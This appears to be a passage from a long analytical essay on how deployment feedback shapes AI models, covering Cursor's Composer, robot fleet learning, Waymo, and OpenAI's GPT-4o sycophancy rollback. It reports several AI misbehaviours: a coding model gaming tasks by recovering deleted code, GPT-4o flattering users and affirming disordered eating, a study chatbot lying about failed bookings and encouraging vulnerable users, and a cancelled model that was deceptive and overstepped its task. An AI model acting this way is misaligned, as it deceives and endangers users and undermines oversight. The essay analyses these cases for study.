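Cursor did catch gaming in simulation a few months later. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes exercises in which the model has to rewrite a feature that was removed from a working program. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and decoded it to recover part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a missing component. AI monitoring tools helped Cursor find both tricks without involving customers.

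Meta's version 12 supports Jackson and colleagues' argument better than their own examples do. The reward model scored the new replies highly, but the A/B test showed that people were chatting less. The test could detect this because Meta had not trained the model directly on engagement. A live measure works as a check on the training reward as long as the two are separate, and Cursor's A/B tests can do the same if they include outcomes the reward omits. A panel of paid programmers using each version for a week might also work, though it would be slower and much smaller.

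### Where Composer's general capability came from

In March 2026, Cursor released Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from another company's model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese* (2026) reports that employees of Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, examined the model and found that it was built on their Kimi K2.5. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger then admitted that leaving this out had been a mistake. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) confirms that the company chose Kimi after comparing it with two other open models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Composer 2.5 uses the same Kimi model. The A/B test described above involved the older Composer 1.5, and the admission does not show which model that version was built on.

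Cursor trained Kimi further in two stages. The model first learned to predict a large body of text, mostly code. It then practised coding tasks through reinforcement learning, in simulations designed to resemble real Cursor sessions as closely as possible. The table compares the further-trained model with the original Kimi on three tests of software work. For the original, it gives both the scores Cursor measured and those Moonshot published.

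| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | – | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

The gain was largest on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. Its tasks resemble customers' work, with short, vague requests and a median of 181 changed lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public tests. The CursorBench tasks also favour a model trained to use Cursor's own tools. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests fixes to public software in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored barely higher than Moonshot reported for Kimi.

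Even the gain on CursorBench is not evidence for live feedback, because the reinforcement learning in the technical report took place in simulation and the test came from internal use by engineers. Customers had a more indirect role. Cursor chose practice tasks to reflect the most common uses of the product, and it based one of its tests for choosing a base model on occasions when earlier versions of Composer had to look something up. Composer 2.5 then used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an independent index of coding agents, close behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with 67 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 65.

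Cursor's Lee Robinson put the share of Composer 2 that came from its base model, Moonshot's Kimi, at about a quarter, but reports differ on what that share measures. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) describes it as a quarter of the computing power behind the final model, while The Decoder describes it as a quarter of the pretraining. For Composer 2.5, the website Build Fast with AI reads a chart from Cursor as showing 15% for the base model and 85% for Cursor's own training.

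These shares measure spending and are a poor guide to where an ability came from. Cursor spent its share almost entirely on software, so Composer's command of ordinary language, and whatever it knows about history or medicine, must come largely from Kimi. Sanger told Bloomberg that Composer 2 "won't help you do your taxes". In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the model is this narrow because its weights have a finite capacity and Cursor would like to use all of it for software engineering.

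Cursor took Composer's general capability from elsewhere and used its knowledge of programmers to specialise the model, so Composer's success is weak evidence about whether programmers' feedback makes a model more general. Kimi does not show that general capability can arise without applications either, because Moonshot has its own chatbot.

Cursor's more recent work comes closer to the question. In July 2026 it released Grok 4.5 with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and in August Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the model as a tool for coding and other office tasks more than a chatbot for consumers. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data showing how developers work with AI agents and how the agents use software tools. This is deployment feedback,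 used to train a model that its makers also intend for finance, law and data science.

Cursor says it deliberately used a broader mix of data than for Composer 2.5, including scientific tasks, research papers and other office work, so that the model would become proficient in many fields. This suggests its engineers did not expect coding data alone to be enough. The coding data may still have helped, because investigating a bug, trying a fix and checking the result involve habits that an accountant also needs. Cursor's announcement reports no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without its users' data, so the size of any such benefit is unknown.

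Grok 4.5 also shows how product data can make a benchmark unreliable. Cursor accidentally included an earlier copy of its own code in the model's training data, and CursorBench draws on its engineers' work with that code. The company left the benchmark out of its published results because it couldn't tell how much the model had gained from the overlap.

### Why kept code is a better signal than a longer chat

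A companion chat has no result outside the conversation. Someone may send 60 messages instead of 50 because the character is good company, because it ends every reply with a question, or because it misunderstood and they had to repeat themselves. Engagement rises in each case. Meta's annotators could tell some of these cases apart, which is one reason Meta trusted them more than its users' clicks. But they were still judging which reply was more engaging, not whether the conversation did the person any good.

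A programmer who accepts an edit finds out whether it works by running the code, testing it or showing it to a colleague. If the edit is bad, there is a good chance that someone will delete or rewrite it. Whether an edit survives therefore depends on more than the programmer's first impression. This feedback usually reaches Composer within an hour, soon enough to connect it with a particular decision.

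Whether an edit lasts is still an imperfect measure of success. Code with a security hole may survive for years because nobody notices, and a good edit may be removed because the customer dropped the feature. Rewarding a model for edits that last also creates an incentive for small, safe changes, and Composer's clarifying questions were an extreme form of this. The signal should also be weaker when users can't read code and judge a program only by its appearance. Such users are much like the customers in Kongsilp's simulation, who thanked the model for changes it had never made.

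Tab's signal falls between those of the two products. Accepting a suggestion is a quick judgement, like a thumbs up, but the programmer is comparing the suggestion with the specific edit they were about to make. Composer's measure depends on what happens to the code afterwards.

The features that make programmers' feedback trustworthy also make it easier to replace, because automatic tests can check code without a customer. Cursor relies on such tests for most of its training. Companion chat can't be tested this way, so Meta needs people to judge its replies, though it can hire them instead of relying on users. Users' reactions to coding tools follow real success fairly closely, but a developer can get much of the same information from simulation. Simulation can't provide this for companion chat, where the gains from human feedback did not clearly extend beyond chat. These cases are some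 evidence against the technical claim that AGI requires applications. However, two products are too few to establish a rule, and fields such as management or medicine may have results that matter but can't be tested automatically.

Live use may become more informative as coding agents take on longer jobs. Jackson and colleagues expect users to check in only every few hours, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because users would be judging finished work. They are also exploring versions of Composer adapted to particular organisations or types of work, where they think live training has an advantage over simulation. Such a version would learn how one company writes its software, which is useful mainly to that company.

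## What robots and vehicles learn from working in factories and on roads

Cursor could train its coding model mostly in simulation because code runs in much the same way on its own computers as on a customer's. A simulated glass, by contrast, may not slip from a robot's grip the way a real wet one does. The internet also has little data on touch, force or rare physical accidents, so physical work is the field most likely to require experience that can only come from doing the job.

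### The 100,000-year data gap

The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model, which handles both text and images. Robots need video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement, and far less of that data exists.

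| Source | Amount | What it lacks for training robots |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images behind a vision-language model | about 100,000 years | Robot movements |
| YouTube | about 35,000 years | Exact 3D motion and force |
| Ambi Robotics' package-sorting machines | 22 years | Variety of tasks |
| Largest dataset from remotely controlled robots | about 1 year | Size |

Video shows how hands move but not how hard they press. Robots in Chinese garment factories have to control that force when they separate two pieces of soft, slippery fabric, because too much distorts the cloth and too little fails to grip it, according to People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). Researchers also struggle to recover precise finger movements from flat images.

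Simulation works well for robots that fly or walk. It is much less reliable for handling objects, because the outcome depends on friction and tiny deformations where surfaces touch. Goldberg writes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Robots would need 100,000 years to catch up if they collected one year of data per year, but they will probably collect it faster. Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026) reports that the Chinese robot maker AgiBot built its 15,000th robot in June 2026, less than three months after its 10,000th. If 15,000 robots recorded their work around the clock, they would collect 100,000 years of data in under seven years. But much of that data would be repetitive. Industry already runs thousands of robots and saves little of their data, partly because a welding robot makes the same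 movements all day.

The comparison also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a language model. Many robot models now start from a pretrained vision-language model, which can already recognise a cup and understand an instruction to put it on a shelf. They need robot data mainly to learn how to move, and nobody knows how much data that takes.

Roboticists disagree about whether to collect more data or rely on conventional engineering in the meantime. The Robot Report describes a companion article in which researchers from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich set out the dispute. Elon Musk and Jensen Huang expect large-scale training to produce robot surgeons, factory workers and butlers within a few years. Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually win but expects it to take longer. He would first use hand-designed methods of geometry and control to make robots reliable enough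 to sell, then train better models on the data from their work. His examples are Waymo's taxis and Ambi's sorting machines. He co-founded Ambi, so he has a stake in this approach.

### How a robot learns from its own attempts

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has published a method called RECAP for learning from such work. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, applied it to a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. They first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robots, which is already more than the one-year dataset in Goldberg's comparison. To teach it a particular job, they then took these steps:

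1. People control the robot remotely to demonstrate the job, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The robot tries the job by itself. A person records whether each attempt succeeded, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct a mistake.
3. A second model, called a value function, learns to estimate from the camera images how many more steps the robot needs to finish. It treats failure as a very large number of steps.
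4. The researchers use these estimates to label each action as positive or negative, depending on how much progress followed. They label every expert correction as positive.
5. The main model trains on all the attempts, including failures, with the labels attached. When the robot works, the model always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that went with progress.

The progress that follows an action is its advantage:

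A = (steps remaining before) − (steps remaining after) − (steps taken)

Say the value function estimates that folding a shirt will take another 100 steps. If the estimate is 70 after ten more steps, the robot has made 30 steps' worth of progress in ten, so A is 20. If the robot instead drops a sleeve and the estimate rises to 110 over those ten steps, A is −20. An action gets a positive label when A is above a threshold that the researchers set for each task.

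Robots learn different things from corrections and outcomes. An expert can show the robot how to recover from a serious mistake that it would rarely escape alone. But taking over disrupts the attempt, and people can't easily demonstrate small improvements in speed. The value function can reward speed because it counts steps.

With this practice, the robots completed more than twice as many tasks per hour when making espresso and folding varied laundry, and failed about half as often, as they did with the same model trained on demonstrations alone. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. For folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of practice, with 300 attempts per round, raised output by 50% without any expert corrections. Assembling cardboard boxes for a factory was harder. Each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections, and output fell after the first round,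 then doubled after the second.

Amin and colleagues restarted each round from the original pretrained model instead of the latest version, and found that this helped prevent drift. It may also remedy the decline in Kongsilp's simulated models, which trained every night. But people still had to judge the attempts, make corrections and put everything back in place for the next try.

### What larger fleets learned in 2026

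Robots can pool their experience, so that all of them can learn from one robot's mistake. *SOP* (2026) describes a system in which a fleet sends its attempts and human corrections to a central model that learns while the robots work. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) built on this system with 16 AgiBot robots and eight tasks, including restocking shelves, brewing tea and packing shoes. In four hours, the robots gathered about 60 hours of combined experience. On the four longest tasks, a single shared model's score rose to 91%, compared with 68% for a model trained only on demonstrations and 77% for the paper's version of RECAP. These scores give credit for each completed step, so they overstate how often the robots finished a whole task without a mistake.

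*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used up to 96 AgiBot robots and required less work from the people supervising them, who only had to record whether each attempt worked and reset the scene. When a robot fails, the system searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for moments similar to roughly the last three seconds before the failure. It then trains the shared model more heavily on what the successful robots did next. The table compares success before and after this training for models that had already learned from demonstrations and expert corrections.

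| Task | Robots in training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone box | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

Six people who controlled the robots remotely did worse than the final models on every task, by an average of 16.7 percentage points. A model that only imitates such operators will copy their clumsiness, which limits what it can learn from paid demonstrations. The final models surpassed the operators by learning from the robots' own practice.

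Training with eight robots made the model worse at stools and phone boxes than it had been at the start. With 16 robots, success at packing phone boxes rose to 86.7%, and with 96 it reached 98.3%. Every robot practised for the same length of time, so larger fleets also had more data, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from more robots and how much from more practice.

### Factory work

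A success rate of 98.3% is still low for a factory, because a robot that packs a phone box every two and a half minutes would fail about once every two and a half hours.

AgiBot has reported much better figures on narrower work. CNN Indonesia's *Disiarkan Live Streaming, Robot Humanoid Rakit 17 Ribu Tablet!* (2026) reports that its robots handled 17,000 tablets over six days in a Longcheer factory in Nanchang, with a success rate of 99.99%. If that rate counts tablets, the robots failed on about two. At another Nanchang plant, AgiBot tested its robots on loading and unloading before they joined the production line. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company agreed with Lens Technology to put dozens of robots on smartphone test lines, where they will also load and unload.

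Manufacturers choose such jobs for robots because the work varies little, but this also limits what a model can learn from it. Handling the ten-thousandth tablet may reveal a rare fault in the gripper, but it provides almost no information about how to cook or repair a pipe.

Less uniform work is harder to automate. At a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany, a robot has to pick a transparent bag of accessories from a cluttered pile and tuck it into a partly filled box. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes how Siemens adapted an earlier Physical Intelligence model to this job. Siemens engineers repeatedly trained the model, watched it fail and recorded new examples of how to recover. They collected 2,535 episodes, about ten hours of data, but the paper still reports recurring failures.

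If each of 10,000 jobs needed ten hours on site, the total would be 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of data, far less than 100,000 years. The real figure could be much higher, because Siemens needed those ten hours for a single movement in a single factory. But the estimate suggests that a pretrained model may need far less robot data than Goldberg's comparison implies.

### Whether the practice has to be commercial

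A robot may need physical practice but not customers. In the fleet experiments, researchers organised the practice and operators supervised it, much as a laboratory's engineers might test a coding model on their own work. The results are strong evidence that robots benefit from learning with real objects, but they give little support for selling robots first.

Companies could instead pay people to control robots remotely, and many are assembling fleets of robots and operators to do so. A person produces at most one hour of robot data per hour of work. If Goldberg's 100,000 years count all 24 hours of each day, about 440,000 people working 2,000 hours each could produce that much data in one year. At an assumed wage of $20,000, that would cost nearly $9 billion, plus the cost of the robots. This is very expensive but not impossible, so the data gap is better evidence that collecting the data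 without customers would be expensive than that AGI needs customers.

Letting robots practise by themselves reduces the need for skilled operators, although somebody still has to reset the scene. A factory can remove some of that work because the next tablet arrives on the line anyway and an inspection station may already check the result. The customer also pays for the robot's time. These advantages help a company with applications, but they mostly make the same kind of data cheaper to collect.

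Customers may be harder to replace as a source of variety. A company that builds ten practice kitchens for its robots gets far less variety than it would from the kitchens of 10,000 customers. A developer could instead pay for access to homes and factories, or use data that others have published. In August 2026, AgiBot released recordings of 14 kinds of task, including plugging in network cables and unlocking doors, which a laboratory can train on without owning a robot. 紫牛新闻's *智元开源AGIBOT WORLD 2026第三期* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists expert demonstrations, successful and failed attempts by models, and human corrections among the data.

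### Whether one job teaches another

The fleet results would be stronger evidence of general capability if packing phones also made a robot better at assembling stools. *Learning from Fleet Experience* trained a separate model for each task, so its results don't show whether this happens. Wang and colleagues trained one model on eight tasks but tested it on the same eight. Their shelf-restocking tests varied the objects, instructions and shop layouts, so they provide evidence of flexibility within one type of work.

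Some evidence suggests that learning transfers between machines. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the gains carried over to two robots that had supplied no training data, though these had the same design as the others and differed only in details such as calibration and wear. Earlier training on corrections from a single robot had sometimes made performance worse, perhaps because the model had adapted to that robot's surroundings and its operator's habits.

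A training method can also transfer to a new robot without the skills learned through it. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the RECAP training procedure to a model with a different design, for humanoid robots in shops, but the researchers still had to collect demonstrations, attempts and corrections for their own robot.

Goldberg expects skills learned in one job to carry over to related ones, as when Ambi moved from sorting packages to stacking them. This example is encouraging because the two jobs involve very different movements, but he does not compare Ambi's stacking robot with one trained without the sorting data.

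While the robots were working, Wang and colleagues updated only the part of the model that generates movements and froze the part that handles images and language. This made updates efficient and protected what the model already knew, but it also meant that 60 hours of practice could not improve the model's language or its understanding of images.

### What Waymo has learned from driving

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, has much more physical experience than any of these fleets. By June 2026 it had recorded 270 million driverless miles, or about 1,200 years of driving at an assumed average of 25 miles an hour.

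Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two ways the company's cars learn. The driving model practises in simulation through reinforcement learning. It also learns from road recordings, which an AI critic searches for poor driving so that Waymo can generate better alternatives for the model to learn from. Waymo tests the new version in simulation and releases it after a safety review.

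Waymo has also learned from driving on roads how to build its simulator. A developer might start by testing a model on replays of recorded scenes, but the other cars in a replay don't react when the model brakes. Waymo therefore uses simulations in which other traffic reacts, and it can make dangerous events far more common in them than on real roads.

Even so, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that simulation and supervised driving cannot replace driverless miles. A person in the car may resolve an unusual situation without noticing. For example, a test driver might wave another motorist through, and the model would never learn what happens when nobody waves. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since few rivals have comparable mileage, but its reasoning is plausible.

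Waymo's safety record is good. The company reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

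These figures compare Waymo with human drivers, so they don't measure how much the cars improved through experience. Lidar, detailed maps, conventional engineering and remote staff also contribute to the results. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that deploying cars safely at scale takes more than better AI (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that the software and vehicles keep changing, so old miles may be weak evidence about the current system.

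Freeway driving is a clearer test of the feedback loop. Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in California in November 2025, after years of autonomous freeway driving. It paused the trips in May 2026 because of incidents at construction zones. It made corrections and gradually restored the service from late July, but its cars kept entering active construction zones. On 5 November, three drove into a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Six days later, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, also citing a car that had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles slowing traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided.

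Years of testing and simulation had evidently not removed this weakness before launch, which supports Waymo's argument that driverless service reveals things other methods miss. But although its engineers knew from feedback where the cars were failing, and had six months, recordings and a simulator to work with, they did not find a reliable fix.

### Whether driving has improved general models

Waymo and Google have the same parent company, Alphabet, so Waymo's driving data could reach Google's general models more easily than it could reach a rival's. However, the published evidence is of transfer from Google's models to Waymo's. Waymo trained part of its driving model using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, whose broad knowledge helps with rare scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, that knowledge can prompt the car to turn around.

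Waymo's simulator also draws on general AI. Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026) reports that the company built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates virtual worlds. The simulator can create scenes Waymo's cars have almost never encountered, such as snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. Gangwar's *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration* (2026) reports that passengers in some cars can talk to Gemini, but the assistant can't steer, choose the route or access real-time driving data.

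Waymo doesn't mention using driving data to improve Gemini in either account of its methods, though Google might not publish such a use. Google has a reason to try it, since Waymo finds that vision-language models don't have enough spatial awareness to drive by themselves. To see whether driving data helps, Google could train two copies of Gemini, one with driving data and one with an equal amount of ordinary video, then test both on spatial problems unrelated to roads.

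### Whether AGI needs physical skill

How much this matters depends on how AGI is defined. If the standard is economically valuable work, that could include fitting pipes and caring for patients, and a system that can't handle objects might fall short however well it reasons. Such a system could still qualify under a definition limited to intellectual work.

People who think a body matters can reply that intellectual work depends on physical experience. An engineer designing a clip has to judge whether it will snap, and a chemist planning an experiment has to know what can go wrong at the bench. If a model could acquire that judgement only by handling things, robots would be part of the route to AGI even under the narrower definition. But engineers and chemists have written a great deal about their failures, which a model can read. The robot experiments don't resolve this, because they measured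 whether models improved at physical tasks, not at design or science.

A developer might also first build a system that excels at intellectual work and then use it to design robots and their training. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, for example, has said that robots come last. For Goldberg, who wants machines that can support an ageing population, AI that can't do physical work would leave much of the job undone.

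## What public release reveals about model behaviour, and what it distorts

Waymo opened freeway trips to the public and then found that its cars could not reliably handle construction zones. A chatbot developer can also discover faults through public release, even if it never trains on its users' conversations. OpenAI has made this a safety policy called iterative deployment, in which it releases one model after another so that it and society can learn from each.

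### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* set out its policy of releasing weaker systems first in 2023. OpenAI argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so a developer that plans in isolation will probably prepare for the wrong problems. Mistakes also do less harm while models are weak, and OpenAI hoped early releases would minimise situations in which it has only "one shot to get it right". Lawmakers and the public would also see what the technology does and could adapt while the stakes were low.

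Studying a released model helps developers prepare for the next one only if the lessons carry over. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. In that case, developers would learn little about AGI from today's products, and could only practise by treating each model with more caution than it seemed to need, as OpenAI did when it held back its early model GPT-2. OpenAI now expects a continuous series of more useful systems, which would make studying the current one in use the best preparation for the next. But it also warns that findings from earlier models or other training methods may not hold for later models, so the case for learning from release is weaker whenever developers change how they train.

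Altman restated OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment in April 2026. He called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, but credited it with leading OpenAI to the policy. He also said that release is not the company's only safety strategy, and that OpenAI may sometimes have to work with governments and other developers to solve a serious problem before going further.

The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* points out that learning from deployment also suits OpenAI's business. This gives OpenAI a reason to accept the argument for gradual release too easily. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and Sutskever, whose company sells nothing, also favours gradual release.

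### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For each one, staff tested many small changes separately and then combined them. Reinforcement learning used several reward signals, including whether answers were correct, safe and popular with users.

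The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Changes that are harmless on their own can cause harm together. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each shifted 20% of the total weight to ratings would therefore pass if tested separately, but together they would favour the flattering reply.

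Before release, the combined model generally scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name flattery as the problem. OpenAI was researching related issues such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for flattery. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts, but released it because users had responded well.

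The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a more dangerous case, first reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI found that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

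By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the fault to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison found that explanation "relatively thin". Willison (2025) welcomed OpenAI's second, much longer account and compared it to a good report on a service outage.

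Both sides of the dispute over applications can cite this episode. Users' approval helped cause the fault, and public use exposed it within three days. But the A/B test, which also relied on real users, had missed it. The test measured ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, which partly reflected the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to win. OpenAI's test therefore lacked the independence that let Meta's A/B test catch a bad version of its companion model.

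OpenAI's own testers had already sensed that something was wrong before the public release, but the release convinced the company to act. OpenAI says it also came to recognise how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which its testers could not have shown it. This use made flattery a more serious fault than it would have been in a tool for writing code.

### How strongly people reward agreement

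Users are often right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as agreement where the situation calls for correction or resistance. The team, at Meta, examined three datasets of human choices between answers. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

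| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and part of it is appropriate. But Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement much more when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, perhaps about who was to blame in a quarrel. Annotators in the Community Alignment project leaned slightly against it. The groups saw different conversations and had different instructions, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of using the public instead of paid annotators. But it suggests that a developer can reduce the bias towards flattery in its feedback by choosing who judges the responses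 and what it asks them.

Even a weak preference can have a large effect if training optimizes for it strongly enough. Suppose people choose the more agreeable of two replies 55% of the time. A standard reward model will score that reply higher by log(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. Training usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for drifting from the starting model. If training reaches its optimum under this penalty, it multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e^(0.2/β). With β at 0.1, the odds rise more than sevenfold, so a model that initially gave each reply half the time will give the agreeable one 88% of the time.

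Actual training may stop well short of that optimum. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps against AI judges. The grading rules either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, which the researchers had picked because they seemed likely to reward flattery. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher when the rules emphasised these values than when they suppressed them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the optimisation method or a combination of the two makes flattery worse.

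The AI judges in that experiment produced flattery without any users. A product can also make a model more flattering after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a matching profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points across 14 models. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen flattery in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used test messages written for invented people, so a developer could check for the same fault before giving its chatbot a memory.

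### What a model can learn from a thumbs up

An earlier experiment suggests that training on users' approval can teach a model much worse habits than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had AI models play users who rated a chatbot's replies. They trained the chatbot, Llama 3 8B, on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, then repeated the cycle with new conversations from the updated model.

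In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but its booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, people told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, and it learned to encourage them.

Real users probably wouldn't all reward such encouragement, so the researchers made only 2% of the simulated users do so. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A reviewer who read the conversations of 100 randomly chosen users would find about two harmful conversations on average, and would have a 13% chance of finding none. Average ratings would not reveal the problem either, because the people at risk were pleased with the replies.

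Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed little or no change. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's test scores. Using a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of making the trip, which is harder to detect.

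Williams and colleagues simulated their users and described the vulnerable ones as gullible, although they report that the effect doesn't depend on that description. GPT-4o's flattery was also widespread rather than aimed at a few people. The experiment is therefore evidence of what this kind of training can produce, but not of what ChatGPT's training did produce.

It also points out that users are at a disadvantage as judges, because their messages give the model a lot of information about them, which it can learn to use in tricks suited to the person rating it. The model usually has no information about individual annotators, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

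The harmful habits carried over to related settings and sometimes to quite different ones. If what a model learns from an application transfers to other work, harmful habits are likely to transfer too.

### Commercial pressure on testing

A company that earns money from new models has a reason to keep testing short. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, lists more frequent releases as a reason it needs tests that scale. Slow checks by experienced staff are hard to scale, and they were the ones that had detected the fault in April 2025. However, neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a deadline. They describe OpenAI as trusting its users' approval over its testers' judgement, which is a different mistake from rushing, although businesses also want their users' approval.

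After the episode, OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. In September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than the previous model on two tests, one of staying within its authorised task and one of reporting what it had done.

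This time OpenAI found the fault before release and cancelled a planned product because of it. But Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, notes that OpenAI had just admitted to several incidents in which its agents got into outside systems, so releasing a less obedient model could have been bad for business as well as unsafe. We can't infer from this one cancellation what the company would do when only safety is at stake.

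### Failures too costly to discover in public

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update in a day, but it could not take back advice that people had already followed. Similarly, if a model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, restoring the previous version does not undo the attack. Learning from public release makes sense only while both the developer and everyone else can survive the developer's mistakes.

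Defenders of the policy accept this limit. *Planning for AGI and beyond* acknowledged that the risks of release might one day outweigh the benefits, and said OpenAI would then change its plans. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* states that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to robustly align and control them, so a developer would have to settle the most important safety questions before release.

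One response is to release powerful models to fewer people. *How we think about safety and alignment* suggests limiting a model to trusted users or a constrained environment, or releasing only tools and technologies that the model has developed. Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos model only to approved organisations. Restricting access protects well against misuse because the developer knows who has access. But it is less likely to reveal the kind of harm that Williams and colleagues describe, since few users at approved organisations will be lonely or gullible.

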